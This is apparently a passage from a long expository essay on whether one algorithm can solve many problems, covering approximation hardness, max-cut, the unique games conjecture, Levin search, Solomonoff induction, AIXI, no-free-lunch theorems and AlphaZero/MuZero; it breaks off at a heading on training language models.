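The sceptic's claim is much stronger for approximate answers. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If a guard at a junction can watch all the streets that meet there, a town that wants every street watched needs a vertex cover, preferably a small one. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and the goal is to find a large one. The vertices outside a vertex cover form an independent set, and vice versa. So in a graph with n vertices, finding a cover of size k is the same task as finding an independent set of size n − k.

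A simple algorithm for vertex cover never uses more than twice as many vertices as necessary. It picks any edge with neither end in the cover, adds both ends, and repeats until no such edge remains. The edges it picks have no vertices in common, and any cover must include at least one end of each, so the smallest cover has at least half as many vertices as the algorithm's.

In a graph of 1,000 vertices joined in 500 separate pairs, the algorithm picks every edge and takes all 1,000 vertices. The smallest cover has 500, one from each pair, so the algorithm's cover is within the guaranteed factor of two. But it leaves an empty independent set, while the largest has 500 vertices.

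The difficulty would remain even with a better approximation. In a graph of 1,000 vertices whose smallest cover has 990, an algorithm that is always within 1% could return a cover of 999. That leaves an independent set of one vertex, when the largest has ten. Reductions preserve "yes" and "no" answers but not, in general, the distance from the best answer. NP-complete problems that are equivalent for exact answers can therefore differ greatly in how well algorithms can approximate them. For the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, polynomial-time algorithms can get as close to the optimum as desired. For independent set, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the optimum on all graphs unless P = NP.

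Translating one problem into another can also lose speed. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT (SAT with at most three variables per condition) takes time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any such function, though still much faster than any polynomial. Fortnow points out that this doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip. Translating a trip through k towns to 3-SAT, with one variable for each pairing of a town and a position in the trip, takes at least k² variables. With that many variables, even the new algorithm would be slower than the existing method, which takes about 2^k steps. He also expects that the new algorithm will never beat CDCL in practice.

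### The max-cut algorithm

One participant in the 2013 thread replied that a single algorithm already gave the best known approximations for a huge class of problems. It was one method, though the sceptic wondered whether it just bundled together all the existing algorithms. The max-cut problem is the easiest way to see how it works.

The max-cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Tossing a coin for each vertex cuts half the edges on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method.

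Each vertex i gets a number xᵢ, which is 1 if the vertex is in one group and −1 if it is in the other. Then (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 is 1 if the edge between i and j is cut and 0 if it is not, so the goal is to maximize the sum of these terms over all edges. This is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Goemans and Williamson relaxed the problem by replacing each number with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions, and each product xᵢxⱼ with the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Semidefinite programming can find the best arrows in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy. The maximum total is at least as large as the best cut, because every cut corresponds to a set of arrows that all point in one of two opposite directions.

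The arrows then have to become a cut again. The algorithm slices the space in half through the centre, in a random direction, and puts the vertices whose arrows lie on the same side in the same group. If two arrows are at an angle θ (in degrees), the slice separates them with probability θ/180. One can compare this with what the edge contributed to the relaxed total:

| Angle between the arrows | Contribution to the total | Chance of a cut | Chance ÷ contribution |
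|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 134° | 0.847 | 0.744 | 0.879 |
| 150° | 0.933 | 0.833 | 0.893 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio never falls below about 0.878, so on average the algorithm cuts at least 87.8% as many edges as the best possible cut. In a triangle, the three arrows point 120° apart and the relaxed total is 2.25. Any slice separates one arrow from the other two, which cuts two edges, the most possible.

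### Raghavendra's theorem

Max-cut is a constraint satisfaction problem, or CSP. A CSP has variables with a limited number of possible values and constraints that each involve only a few variables. The goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. In max-cut, every constraint requires two variables to differ. Other CSPs include 3-SAT and graph colouring with a fixed number of colours.

Researchers had designed separate approximation algorithms for many CSPs. Raghavendra and Steurer observed in *How to Round Any CSP* that these algorithms all used roughly the same relaxation but differed in how they turned arrows back into an answer. In 2008 Raghavendra proved in *Optimal Algorithms and Inapproximability Results for Every CSP?* that one simple relaxation gives the best possible approximation ratio for every CSP, provided that the unique games conjecture is true.

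The step from arrows back to an answer can also be generic. In Raghavendra and Steurer's version, the algorithm projects the arrows at random into a space with few dimensions and merges variables whose arrows end up close together. This leaves a smaller problem, which the algorithm solves by brute force. The size of that problem depends on the accuracy required but not on the number of variables. Mechanical search replaces the random slice that Goemans and Williamson had to think of, although the reduced problem can still be enormous in practice.

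"Best possible" refers to the worst-case guarantee, which can be weak. Setting the variables by coin toss satisfies each 3-SAT condition on three different variables with probability 7/8, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless P = NP. The optimal algorithm can therefore guarantee about 875 out of 1,000 conditions, which doesn't help a chip designer who needs all of them satisfied.

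The theorem is also about the number of constraints satisfied, whereas the 2013 reply described the task as violating as few as possible. Suppose the best answer to a problem with 1,000 constraints violates 10, and an algorithm finds one that violates 20. The algorithm's answer satisfies 99% as many constraints as the best one but violates twice as many. *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III* (2026) studies violations in problems that have a constraint on every group of variables. For some types of constraint, an algorithm can get as close to the optimum as one likes in slightly more than polynomial time. For others, it is NP-hard even to keep the number of violations within a factor of the optimum that grows as a power of the number of variables.

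Knowing more about the input can also help. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, call the general theory "coarse". If no vertex has more than d edges, their algorithm can improve on 0.878 by roughly 1/d. It nudges each vertex towards one side or the other, according to its neighbours, before making the slice. They also show that no fast algorithm can do much better. So the best algorithm for the whole class can still do worse than a more specialised one on part of it.

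### The unique games conjecture and P versus NP

Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture in 2002. One version concerns equations of the form x − y = b, where the arithmetic wraps around at some prime number p, as a clock's does at 12. If all the equations can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because choosing a value for one variable determines the values of all the variables connected to it. The conjecture says that if p is large enough, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1% of the equations, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them.

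For years many experts doubted the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and others proved a result that went about halfway to proving it. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) quotes Boaz Barak, until then one of the most vocal doubters, calling the result very strong evidence for the conjecture.

An OpenAI model has since proved the conjecture. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (Aaronson, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, 2026). The proof is itself a reduction, which translates any 3-SAT problem into a unique games problem in polynomial time (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). If the 3-SAT problem has a solution, nearly all the constraints of the new problem can be satisfied, and if it has none, hardly any can. A fast way to tell these two cases apart would therefore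 also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Raghavendra's theorem no longer depends on an unproved conjecture about unique games, so his method is optimal unless P = NP. The same release also included direct proofs, which do not use unique games, for max-cut and for all CSPs. As recently as August 2026, *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* listed the question for max-cut as open. Without the conjecture, researchers had been able to rule out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, well above Goemans and Williamson's 0.878. The simple algorithm for vertex cover is also optimal unless P = NP, because Khot and Oded Regev had shown that the conjecture rules out any factor below two.

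P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. AI models proved an algebraic counterpart in November, but Eurasia Review explains that this does not settle the original question. If P turned out to equal NP, approximation would matter much less, because polynomial-time algorithms would exist for the exact answers.

### Stating the problem

Not every NP-complete problem needs its own algorithm. Two human-designed algorithms, CDCL and Raghavendra's method, work on problems that their designers never considered. However, someone still has to put each problem into the right form.

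This requires less guidance than the General Problem Solver did. To give the river-crossing puzzle to a SAT solver, a person describes who can be on which bank after each of 11 crossings, which boat trips are legal and where everyone must end up. The person doesn't have to specify which differences matter most or that people sometimes have to row back. But a good translation may still contain human insight. For the 21 exams, a few well-chosen extra variables make a short proof possible, and a plain solver is unlikely to add them. A solver also can't decide that conflicts between exams should matter to a college.

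In principle, even the problem of proving the theorems on the sceptic's list could be translated into SAT. Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines is a problem in NP, because a computer can check each line. Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including P versus NP. The joke was that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven million by using the result to solve the other six. A fast enough SAT solver would have been the single algorithm the sceptic asked for, provided that someone first wrote each theorem in formal language. Existing solvers are far too slow to find long proofs this way.

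## Algorithms that are universal in principle

SAT solvers and approximation algorithms can handle many problems, but only after a person has translated each one into a particular form. Theorists have shown that, with some qualifications, one short program could solve every well-defined problem given only an exact statement of what counts as a solution. The programs they have described are far too slow to use in their current form.

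### Universal machines

Alan Turing took the first step in 1936. A Turing machine is an imagined computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a finite table of rules. Most such machines do a single job, such as adding two numbers. Turing showed that one of them, the universal machine U, can do the job of any other. If i is a description of a machine T, and x is the input for T, then

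U(i, x) = T(x).

U is what programmers now call an interpreter. It reads T's description and carries out T's rules one by one. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers are universal in this sense, which is why the same phone chip can run a calendar, a chess program and a SAT solver.

This kind of universality does not make a machine good at solving problems. A phone cannot play chess until it has a chess program, and the programmer supplied the methods specific to chess.

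Turing also proved that some precisely defined problems have no algorithmic solution. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. So "every well-defined problem" can only mean every problem that some algorithm solves.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to solve problems without a programmer having to design an algorithm for each one. In the simplest case, there are two programs, and nobody knows which is faster on a problem. One can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone, as Marcus Hutter's introduction *Algorithmic Information Theory* points out.

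Levin did the same with all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot have equal shares of the computing time. Instead, a program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)), which is a half for a one-bit program and a quarter for a two-bit program. The shares add up to no more than 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another, which is easy to arrange. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version for a computer that does one thing at a time:

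1. Set the budget t to 2 steps.
2. Take every program of at most log₂ t bits, and run it for up to t × 2^(−l(p)) steps.
3. If a program produces an answer, check it, and stop if it is correct.
4. Otherwise, double t and return to step 2.

Suppose there are only three programs, 0, 10 and 11, and program 10 solves the problem in four steps. With a budget of 8 steps, program 0 gets four and the others get two each, so program 10 can't finish. With a budget of 16, they get eight, four and four, and the search succeeds.

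Let T(p) be the number of steps it takes to run p and check its answer. If p solves the problem, the search takes at most

2^(l(p)) × T(p)

steps when all the programs run side by side. Restarting them, as in the version above, adds a small constant factor. The bound holds for every p that works, including the best one, although nobody has to know which one that is. In this sense the search does what the sceptic of 2013 wanted, because it finds a method for a new task by itself.

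The factor 2^(l(p)) can make the search impractically long even for short programs. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen characters of text, but 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. Even if the program needed only 1,000 steps, the search could take about 1.3 × 10^33 steps. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 million years. For a 40-bit program that also ran in 1,000 steps, the same computer would need about a millisecond.

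However large this factor is, it does not grow with the input. So if P equals NP, some program finds solutions to SAT problems in polynomial time, and Levin's search does too whenever a solution exists. People would already have the algorithm, but its constant factor might make it too slow to use.

Levin's search also requires a fast way to check answers. It can find an exam timetable but can never report that there is none. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed both the checker and the multiplying factor. His algorithm starts with any correct program for a task, however slow, and divides its time as follows:

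- 10% goes on listing all possible mathematical proofs, to find any which show that another program always gives the same results within some time limit.
- 10% goes on calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
- 80% goes on running whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

On large inputs, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that has a proof of its correctness and its time limit, provided the time limit is quick to calculate. Hutter's example was multiplying two n × n grids of numbers, which takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. He did not know whether a method with about n² log n steps existed. If one did, and it had the required proof, his algorithm would also take on the order of n² log n steps on large grids, even if nobody had discovered the method. But the algorithm also adds a fixed delay, which doubles with every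 extra bit in the proof. A proof of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, could add more than 10^300 steps.

### Simplicity and prediction

Levin's search needs a problem whose answers a program can check. Much of intelligence involves predicting things that have not happened yet, where no checker is available. The theory of universal prediction relies on a definition of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity:

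K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is a string of zeros and ones, p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits and U is a universal machine. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings cannot be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are at least 11 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can have a description that saves 11 bits or more.

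The value of K(x) depends on the choice of U, but any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing machines adds at most the length of the interpreter to K(x). No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x.

Ray Solomonoff had already applied a similar idea to prediction in the early 1960s. Suppose someone taking an intelligence test has to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would say 10, using the rule 2k for the number in position k. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives another rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which produces the same four numbers, followed by 58. Solomonoff induction keeps every rule that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. If the first rule took 20 bits to write down and the second took 50, the first would count about a billion times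 as much.

Solomonoff's formula for the weight of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum is over all programs p whose output on U begins with x. One can think of M(x) as the chance that U would print x if someone wrote its program by tossing a coin. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

Solomonoff's predictor learns quickly. Suppose that a computable process μ generates the data, and that we sum the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over all steps. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves that the expected total is at most K(μ) × ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ). For a process with a 100-bit description, this bound is about 69, however long the sequence is. So 100 bits of complexity slows Levin's search by a factor of 10^30 but adds only a modest amount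 of error to Solomonoff's predictor. However, the predictor requires unlimited computation. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close the approximation is.

### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

In 2000 Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictions with planning. The result, AIXI, is an agent, meaning a system that repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. It has no information about its environment at the start, except that some program could compute how the environment behaves. At time t it chooses the action

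aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × W.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- aₜ, oₜ and rₜ are the action, observation and reward at time t, and m is how many further steps the agent looks ahead.
- Each "max" picks the best action at one step, and the Σ that follows adds up the results for every observation and reward that might come next. "Arg max" stands for the first action in the best plan.
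- W is the sum of 2^(−l(q)) over every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ, produces exactly the observations and rewards from o₁r₁ to oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ.

AIXI's calculation resembles Deep Blue's minimax search, but it weighs everything the environment might do, whereas minimax assumes an opponent's best reply. AIXI also isn't programmed with the rules of the game, so it treats every program that fits its experience so far as a candidate for the rules.

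Shane Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a measure of intelligence, which they defined informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. The sum is over every computable environment μ whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of its shortest description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

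Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. *Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue below a trivial program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that this score is an average, so other agents may do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

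*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects weighting them by simplicity on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. François Chollet has proposed a rival measure, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

A more technical problem is that the ranking depends on U. A poor choice of U does limited harm to a pure predictor, because incoming data eventually correct it, but an agent's actions affect what data it gets. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that some choices of U make AIXI behave very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one of these, the "dogmatic prior", which gives most of the weight to environments where any departure from a fixed routine brings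 zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to the routine, however poor, and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Its intelligence, measured with a different U, can be close to the minimum. So even an agent as general as AIXI depends on its designer to choose a suitable U.

### Running an approximation

AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictions. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no algorithm can keep revising its guess at AIXI's action and be sure of eventually settling on the right one. Part of the difficulty is choosing between actions whose values are equal or almost equal. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. An algorithm that keeps revising its guess at this agent's action will eventually settle on the right one, though there is no guarantee of how long this will take.

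Veness and colleagues built something much more modest that runs on an ordinary workstation. In place of all programs, their agent uses rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, with more weight on simpler rules. In place of all possible futures, it samples between 250 and 25,000 before each action, depending on the task. They tested it on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. It came close to optimal play on eight of them, with the following amounts of practice on four:

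| Task | Actions taken in practice | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Avoiding a tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

Nobody knew the best possible score on the ninth task, a version of Pacman in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings.

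The same program learned all of these games, whereas Deep Blue's chips could not have been reprogrammed to do so. But half a million moves is a lot of practice for tic-tac-toe. The researchers also chose how to encode each task in bits, how many past bits the agent could use (from 32 to 96) and how many steps it looked ahead (two in poker, twelve in a featureless grid). They still supplied much less than the General Problem Solver needed in a task environment.

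*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents a universal agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without first building a model of the environment. However, according to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force versions of universal algorithms need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in measured intelligence.

### No free lunch

Another objection would apply even with unlimited computation. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s concern learners that see part of a data set and predict the rest. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, distinguish two versions. David Wolpert proved the first, that all learners are right equally often on unseen examples when averaged over every possible problem. For yes-or-no questions, they are right 50% of the time, no better than chance. In the second version, every learner does badly on some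 problem that another learner solves perfectly.

The first version is easy to prove for a small case. Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, A, B and C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. A learner sees the values at A and B and has to predict the value at C.

| Values seen at A and B | Functions that fit (values at A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 and 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010 and 011 |
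| 1, 0 | 100 and 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110 and 111 |

The two functions in each row differ only at C. Whatever the learner predicts for a row, it is right about one function and wrong about the other, so it is right about four of the eight. This is true whether it expects C to match B or to differ from B.

The same count works for any finite number of points and values. To do better than chance, a learner must favour some functions before it sees any data. This preference is its inductive bias.

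*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the theorem also rules out learning the right bias from experience. If every series of problems is equally likely, past problems give no information about the next one. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a fixed function and surviving only if its function gives the right answer each day. If the population starts with all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. So evolution would not explain where a useful bias comes from unless it had started with one.

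The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, and it has come up in the argument between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, over whether human intelligence is general.

### Real problems are not random

The average over all possible problems gives almost all the weight to problems without a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are very different from these, so one learner can handle many of them. They showed that trained networks could compress the labels in various real data sets, which is practically impossible with random labels.

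They also looked for a bias towards simplicity in the networks themselves. In one experiment, they converted each row of data tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained small networks of a type designed for photographs on these images. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights gave higher probabilities to simple sequences.

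In practice, a person often chooses a type of network for each task, but Goldblum and colleagues calculate that fitting a model to the task need not depend on this choice. An automatic procedure could test 100 million candidate models on 20,000 examples and keep the most accurate. With over 99% probability, that model's accuracy on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on the test. Picking one of 100 million models takes less than 27 bits of information, so the person's choice contributes rather little information.

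*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven distributions, so dropping the assumption that all inputs are equally likely does not remove the limit altogether. But learning can require far less data when the inputs are concentrated on a few possibilities.

It is harder to answer the philosophical objection that a pattern's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) counts the choice of language as part of the learner's bias. It also suggests that data sets may be simple partly because of how people collect and classify them. If so, people have partly fitted the problems to the learner before it starts learning.

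Ebtekar and his co-authors try to avoid searching for an absolute standard of simplicity by measuring the length of a description for someone who already has certain information. To a person with a copy of *Hamlet*, the words "text of Hamlet" are a complete description of the play, while someone without one would need the whole text. They adapt Solomonoff's predictor in the same way, by giving its programs access to everything already known. Another predictor can then beat it by more than a small amount only if that predictor's code contains extra information about the data. Such a predictor may exist mathematically, but nobody could write it except by luck. This is a good reason to start with short programs, but it doesn't guarantee that the next problem will have a pattern.

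Some researchers think that large networks roughly approximate Solomonoff's ideal, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues for language models. Li and Teng (2026) found in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that if a predictor is within η of the ideal, its extra error averaged over environments is at most proportional to η, though the error can be worse in particular environments. Nobody can measure η for an actual language model, because the ideal is uncomputable.

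### Why powerful predictors are complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proved in 2006 that no computable predictor is both nearly as short as Solomonoff's one-line formula and nearly as good. The proof takes any computable predictor p and constructs a sequence that p always predicts wrongly. The first bit is the opposite of p's first prediction, the second is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the first, and so on. Yet the sequence is hardly more complex than p, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of p and a few extra instructions.

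A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it is supposed to learn. Legg also showed that predictors of about this size exist, but that mathematicians cannot identify very powerful ones by proof. He estimated that for complexities beyond roughly 1,000 bits, no proof in a standard formal system can confirm that a particular predictor has this ability.

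The theorem does not rule out a short algorithm that is general in a slightly narrower sense, because the sequences that require complex predictors are extraordinarily slow to compute. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. Any sequence that people could generate on a real computer for long would meet this condition. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows the first one whose output matches.

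A short program can therefore predict practically any sequence of bits that a computer could produce, if we ignore how long the program takes to run. After 50 bits, it may need about 5 × 10^30 steps to predict the next one.

### The price of universality

Levin's search shows that a person can write a short algorithm that works across domains, at least for problems with checkable answers. The theory does not establish whether any algorithm can do this with a practical amount of computation for the problems people care about.

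One approach is to give up full universality and aim for optimality only within a limited set of programs, which somebody has to choose. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes Levin's search as an inspiration for practical methods of this kind that lose little time.

Another approach, which Solomonoff suggested in the 1980s, is to let the search learn from earlier problems. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) develops this idea. A solver that has already found many useful routines can describe a new program briefly by referring to them. If this reduces the 100-bit program to 30 bits, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about 10^9, and the search takes about a microsecond instead of 40 million years.

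Achille and Soatto prove that, in the best case, the logarithm of this speed-up equals the information shared by the past data and the new solution, which is 70 bits in the example. This shared information can never exceed the complexity of the process that generates the problems. If a 50-bit program generated them all, experience could make solving them at most 2^50 times faster. Problems must therefore have enough pattern for a learner to beat chance, but experience saves little time unless they also share many reusable methods.

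A fast enough computer would make learning from experience unnecessary. Achille and Soatto point out that as computing power grows, a system can score higher by brute force, with less insight. They propose judging intelligence by success per unit of time or computation. By that standard, Levin's search without any experience is close to the least intelligent method that can solve every problem.

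## Designing the learner instead of the solution

Levin's search starts every task from nothing, which is largely why it takes so long. Most of today's AI systems do the slow part in advance, by training a network that can then respond in seconds. Nobody has to specify how to play chess well, but people still decide what the learner practises on and what counts as success.

DeepMind's programs for board games relied on less human knowledge with each version. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of games between people. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero, which followed in late 2017, did not include the parts that worked only for Go, and it learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well.

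### AlphaZero

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. For any position, the network calculates a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search uses the probabilities to focus on promising moves, and the value serves the same purpose as Deep Blue's evaluation function. Before training, the network's weights are random, so its probabilities and values are useless.

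The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, runs hundreds of simulations before each move. A simulation goes as follows:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree of moves examined so far, always choosing the move with the highest score.
2. On reaching a position that is not in the tree yet, add it and use the network to calculate its move probabilities and value.
3. Go back along the path and include this value in the running average for each move on it.

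Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the formula for the score of a move a:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

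Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves, and values go from 0 to 1:

| Move | Times tried | Average value | Network's probability | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| B | 25 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| C | 5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.66 |

The next simulation tries B. The network initially preferred A, but the positions after B have turned out better. C looks poor, but its bonus is already the largest because the search has hardly tried it. If the search had never tried C, its bonus would be 1.26, more than enough to put it first.

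Deep Blue's minimax passes a single evaluation up from the bottom of the tree, so one large error can decide the move. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out.

AlphaZero learns by playing both sides of a game, with 800 simulations before each move. It then picks a move at random, favouring those that the search tried most often. When the game ends, every position in it becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

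(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), v is the value the network predicted, p(a) is its probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of simulations that tried a. The squared term is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the sum pulls its probabilities towards the conclusions of the search. If the network gave B a probability of 30% but the search ended up trying it 60% of the time, training raises B's probability. The next search then starts from a better guess and gets further with the same 800 simulations.

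For chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games. A person playing 20 games a day would need about 6,000 years to play that many. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to train the network.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list everything they told the program about each game:

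- the rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game
- the board's grid, which the structure of the network matched
- a way to encode positions and moves, including special rules such as castling
- the typical number of legal moves, which determined how much randomness to add so that the program would explore
- a maximum length for games

The list contains no piece values, openings or advice on king safety. AlphaZero still found the 12 most popular human openings by itself.

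Some of the knowledge that DeepMind removed had been useful. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each position. This does not work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero in a later evaluation.

### The matches against Stockfish

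Stockfish was the world champion among chess programs in 2016. At the time it worked much like Deep Blue, with an evaluation function written by people and alpha-beta search. DeepMind published two sets of results against it, the later one in Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *AlphaZero*:

| | 2017 paper | 2018 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
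| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |

ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* reports that critics of the first match said AlphaZero had run on a supercomputer and its opponent, Stockfish, had been crippled. In the second match, Stockfish had the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship, and AlphaZero won again. According to the chess site chess24, AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which means it examined about 10,000 times fewer positions, but it lost with a thirtieth of the time.

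AlphaZero examined trillions of positions in training. This search gave it knowledge that made search less necessary during games, so its play is far from brute force. Deep Blue's team had spent years adding such knowledge by hand.

### MuZero

AlphaZero still needed a programmer to supply the exact rules of each game. Its search used them to determine the legal moves, the position after a move and whether the game was over. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the rules from these three parts of the search in AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which needed much less from the programmer.

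MuZero's network converts its input, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, it predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. It also predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero does from each position. Training adjusts the network only to predict rewards, values and moves more accurately, up to five moves ahead, so the hidden states don't have to resemble a board.

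The program still receives the legal moves in the actual position and the result of the real game, but it has to learn everything else about how the game works. Illegal moves never occur in the games it trains on, so the network quickly learns not to predict them.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games, and its median score across them was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score.

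The designers adjusted the method for particular games. In chess they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight, because it could not otherwise predict certain draws. In Atari they gave it the last 32 screens and cut the number of simulations from 800 to 50. The method did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, whereas one person can learn both chess and Go. The chess network could not take a Go board as input because it was built for 119 layers of 8 × 8 squares, while the Go network took 17 layers of 19 × 19 points. Their outputs also differed, covering 4,672 possible moves in chess and 362 in Go.

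### Training a language model

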